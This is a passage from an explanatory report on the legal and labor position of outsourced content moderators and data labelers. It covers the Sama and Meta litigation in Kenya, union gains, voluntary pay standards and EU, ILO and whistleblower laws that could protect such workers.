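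The moderators' best chance of payment is therefore a judgment against Meta. Motaung wants the court to hold Meta and Sama jointly and severally liable, which would normally allow claimants to collect the full amount from either company. If the court instead accepts that Sama was the only employer, the moderators could win and still receive almost nothing. The liquidation also makes it urgent to preserve Sama's records and keep its former managers available as witnesses.

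### What unions and voluntary standards have won

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay outsourced moderators in the United States $52 million in a settlement, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement does not establish that Facebook employed the moderators, but it shows that a client can compensate them without first resolving that question.

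Unions have won smaller, quicker gains, which a client's decision can undo. The AWU won a raise for American raters, but Google later ended its contract with their employer's parent company. In Dublin, the CWU turned Covalen's proposed job cuts into a public dispute, but the number of cuts barely fell.

Unions can also disagree about what to accept. In Barcelona, the largest unions agreed to a package for the moderators whom Telus dismissed. A smaller union, FIST, calls the dismissals retaliation and has asked a court to cancel them, The Straits Times reports. More than half of the workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. If the court agrees with FIST, the workers could get more than the package gives them, though the case may take years.

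Voluntary standards can improve working conditions where no union has bargaining power. After Fairwork's first assessment, Sama began offering contracts that lasted as long as its projects, but that protection ran out when Meta ended its project in 2026. Sama's pay floor also covers only people who still work there.

A pay floor would last longer if the client imposed it on every supplier and published it. Anthropic has not done this with its standards for data-work platforms. The value of the Data Labelers Association's draft code will also depend on whether clients write it into their contracts and pay for any extra time.

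### Whether lawsuits and rules drive jobs away

Governments and vendors fear that clients will leave a country where workers can easily sue them. Meta's move to Ghana is the best evidence for this. Foxglove links Meta's departure from Kenya to the court's protection of the moderators' contracts, and Majorel complained that the injunction stopped it from doing the work it had hired people for.

But the order of events makes other causes possible. Sama announced its exit in January 2023, before the larger group sued and five months before Ongaya's order, although Motaung's case was already under way. The order covered moderators serving eastern and southern Africa wherever they worked, so it may still have applied to Meta's moderation in Ghana. Lawyers have since begun investigating conditions in Accra too.

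Meta has also cut outsourced work in Barcelona and Dublin while automating more of its moderation, and WeeTracker reports that Meta moved some contracts to cheaper providers. The Ghana move alone is therefore not enough to separate the effect of litigation from the effects of price and automation. A fair test would compare the contracts lost by suppliers whose workers sued with those lost by similar suppliers whose workers didn't.

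The fear still has an economic basis, because even if a stricter rule left Kenya far cheaper than a rich country, a neighboring country without the rule might be cheaper still. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* points out that Kenyan outsourcing depends on a small number of foreign clients, which gives each client more power to threaten to leave.

Kenya's politicians have tended to side with the clients. Gathimba writes that the government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has effectively backed Meta in the Ethiopian case. The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which went before Kenya's Senate in 2024, proposed making outsourcing firms, rather than their clients, responsible for workers' claims. Under such a rule, Sama's moderators could have only a liquidated company to sue.

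The Oversight Lab, an African rights group, wants the opposite. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the group is demanding compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Making clients share liability would give them a reason to check a vendor's finances and working conditions before signing. It could also raise prices or send some orders to other countries, so Kenya would benefit if its neighbors adopted similar rules.

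### Laws that could follow the work

A law in the client's home country or main markets is harder to escape by changing suppliers. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to look for and address human rights abuses in their supply chains, including outside Europe, and it can apply to American companies with enough European revenue. But EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to limit it to fewer companies, delay its duties until 2029 and drop the EU-wide rule on civil liability. Workers in Nairobi would therefore need another law that let them sue for damages.

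The EU's Platform Work Directive is less useful to Sama's workers because it covers work done inside the EU. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. Under the directive, a person is presumed to be an employee when the facts show that a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also requires people to oversee important automated decisions. These rules could help a freelance rater in Lisbon whose account a platform closes, but Sama's workers already had employment contracts. Their dispute is over which company is legally responsible for those contracts.

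The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that sets labor standards, scheduled a final vote on a platform work convention for June 2026. ILO conventions bind only countries that ratify them. They normally take effect a year after two countries ratify, so this one could not bind any country before mid-2027. It would protect a labeler on a platform such as Remotasks only if the labeler's government ratified and enforced it, and that government may want to keep the platform's business.

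Whistleblower laws can also leave outsourced workers unprotected. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. It does not protect contractors, so a red teamer at a vendor could report a dangerous flaw and have no protection under the act. A US Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover independent contractors.

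The EU's whistleblower directive reaches further down the supply chain, covering people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It protects reports about breaches of privacy law and the AI Act, so a worker in Dublin who reported misuse of smart-glasses footage might be protected. A worker in Nairobi would have more trouble using the directive, because any dismissal would fall under Kenyan law. Complaints about low pay or trauma are generally outside its scope.
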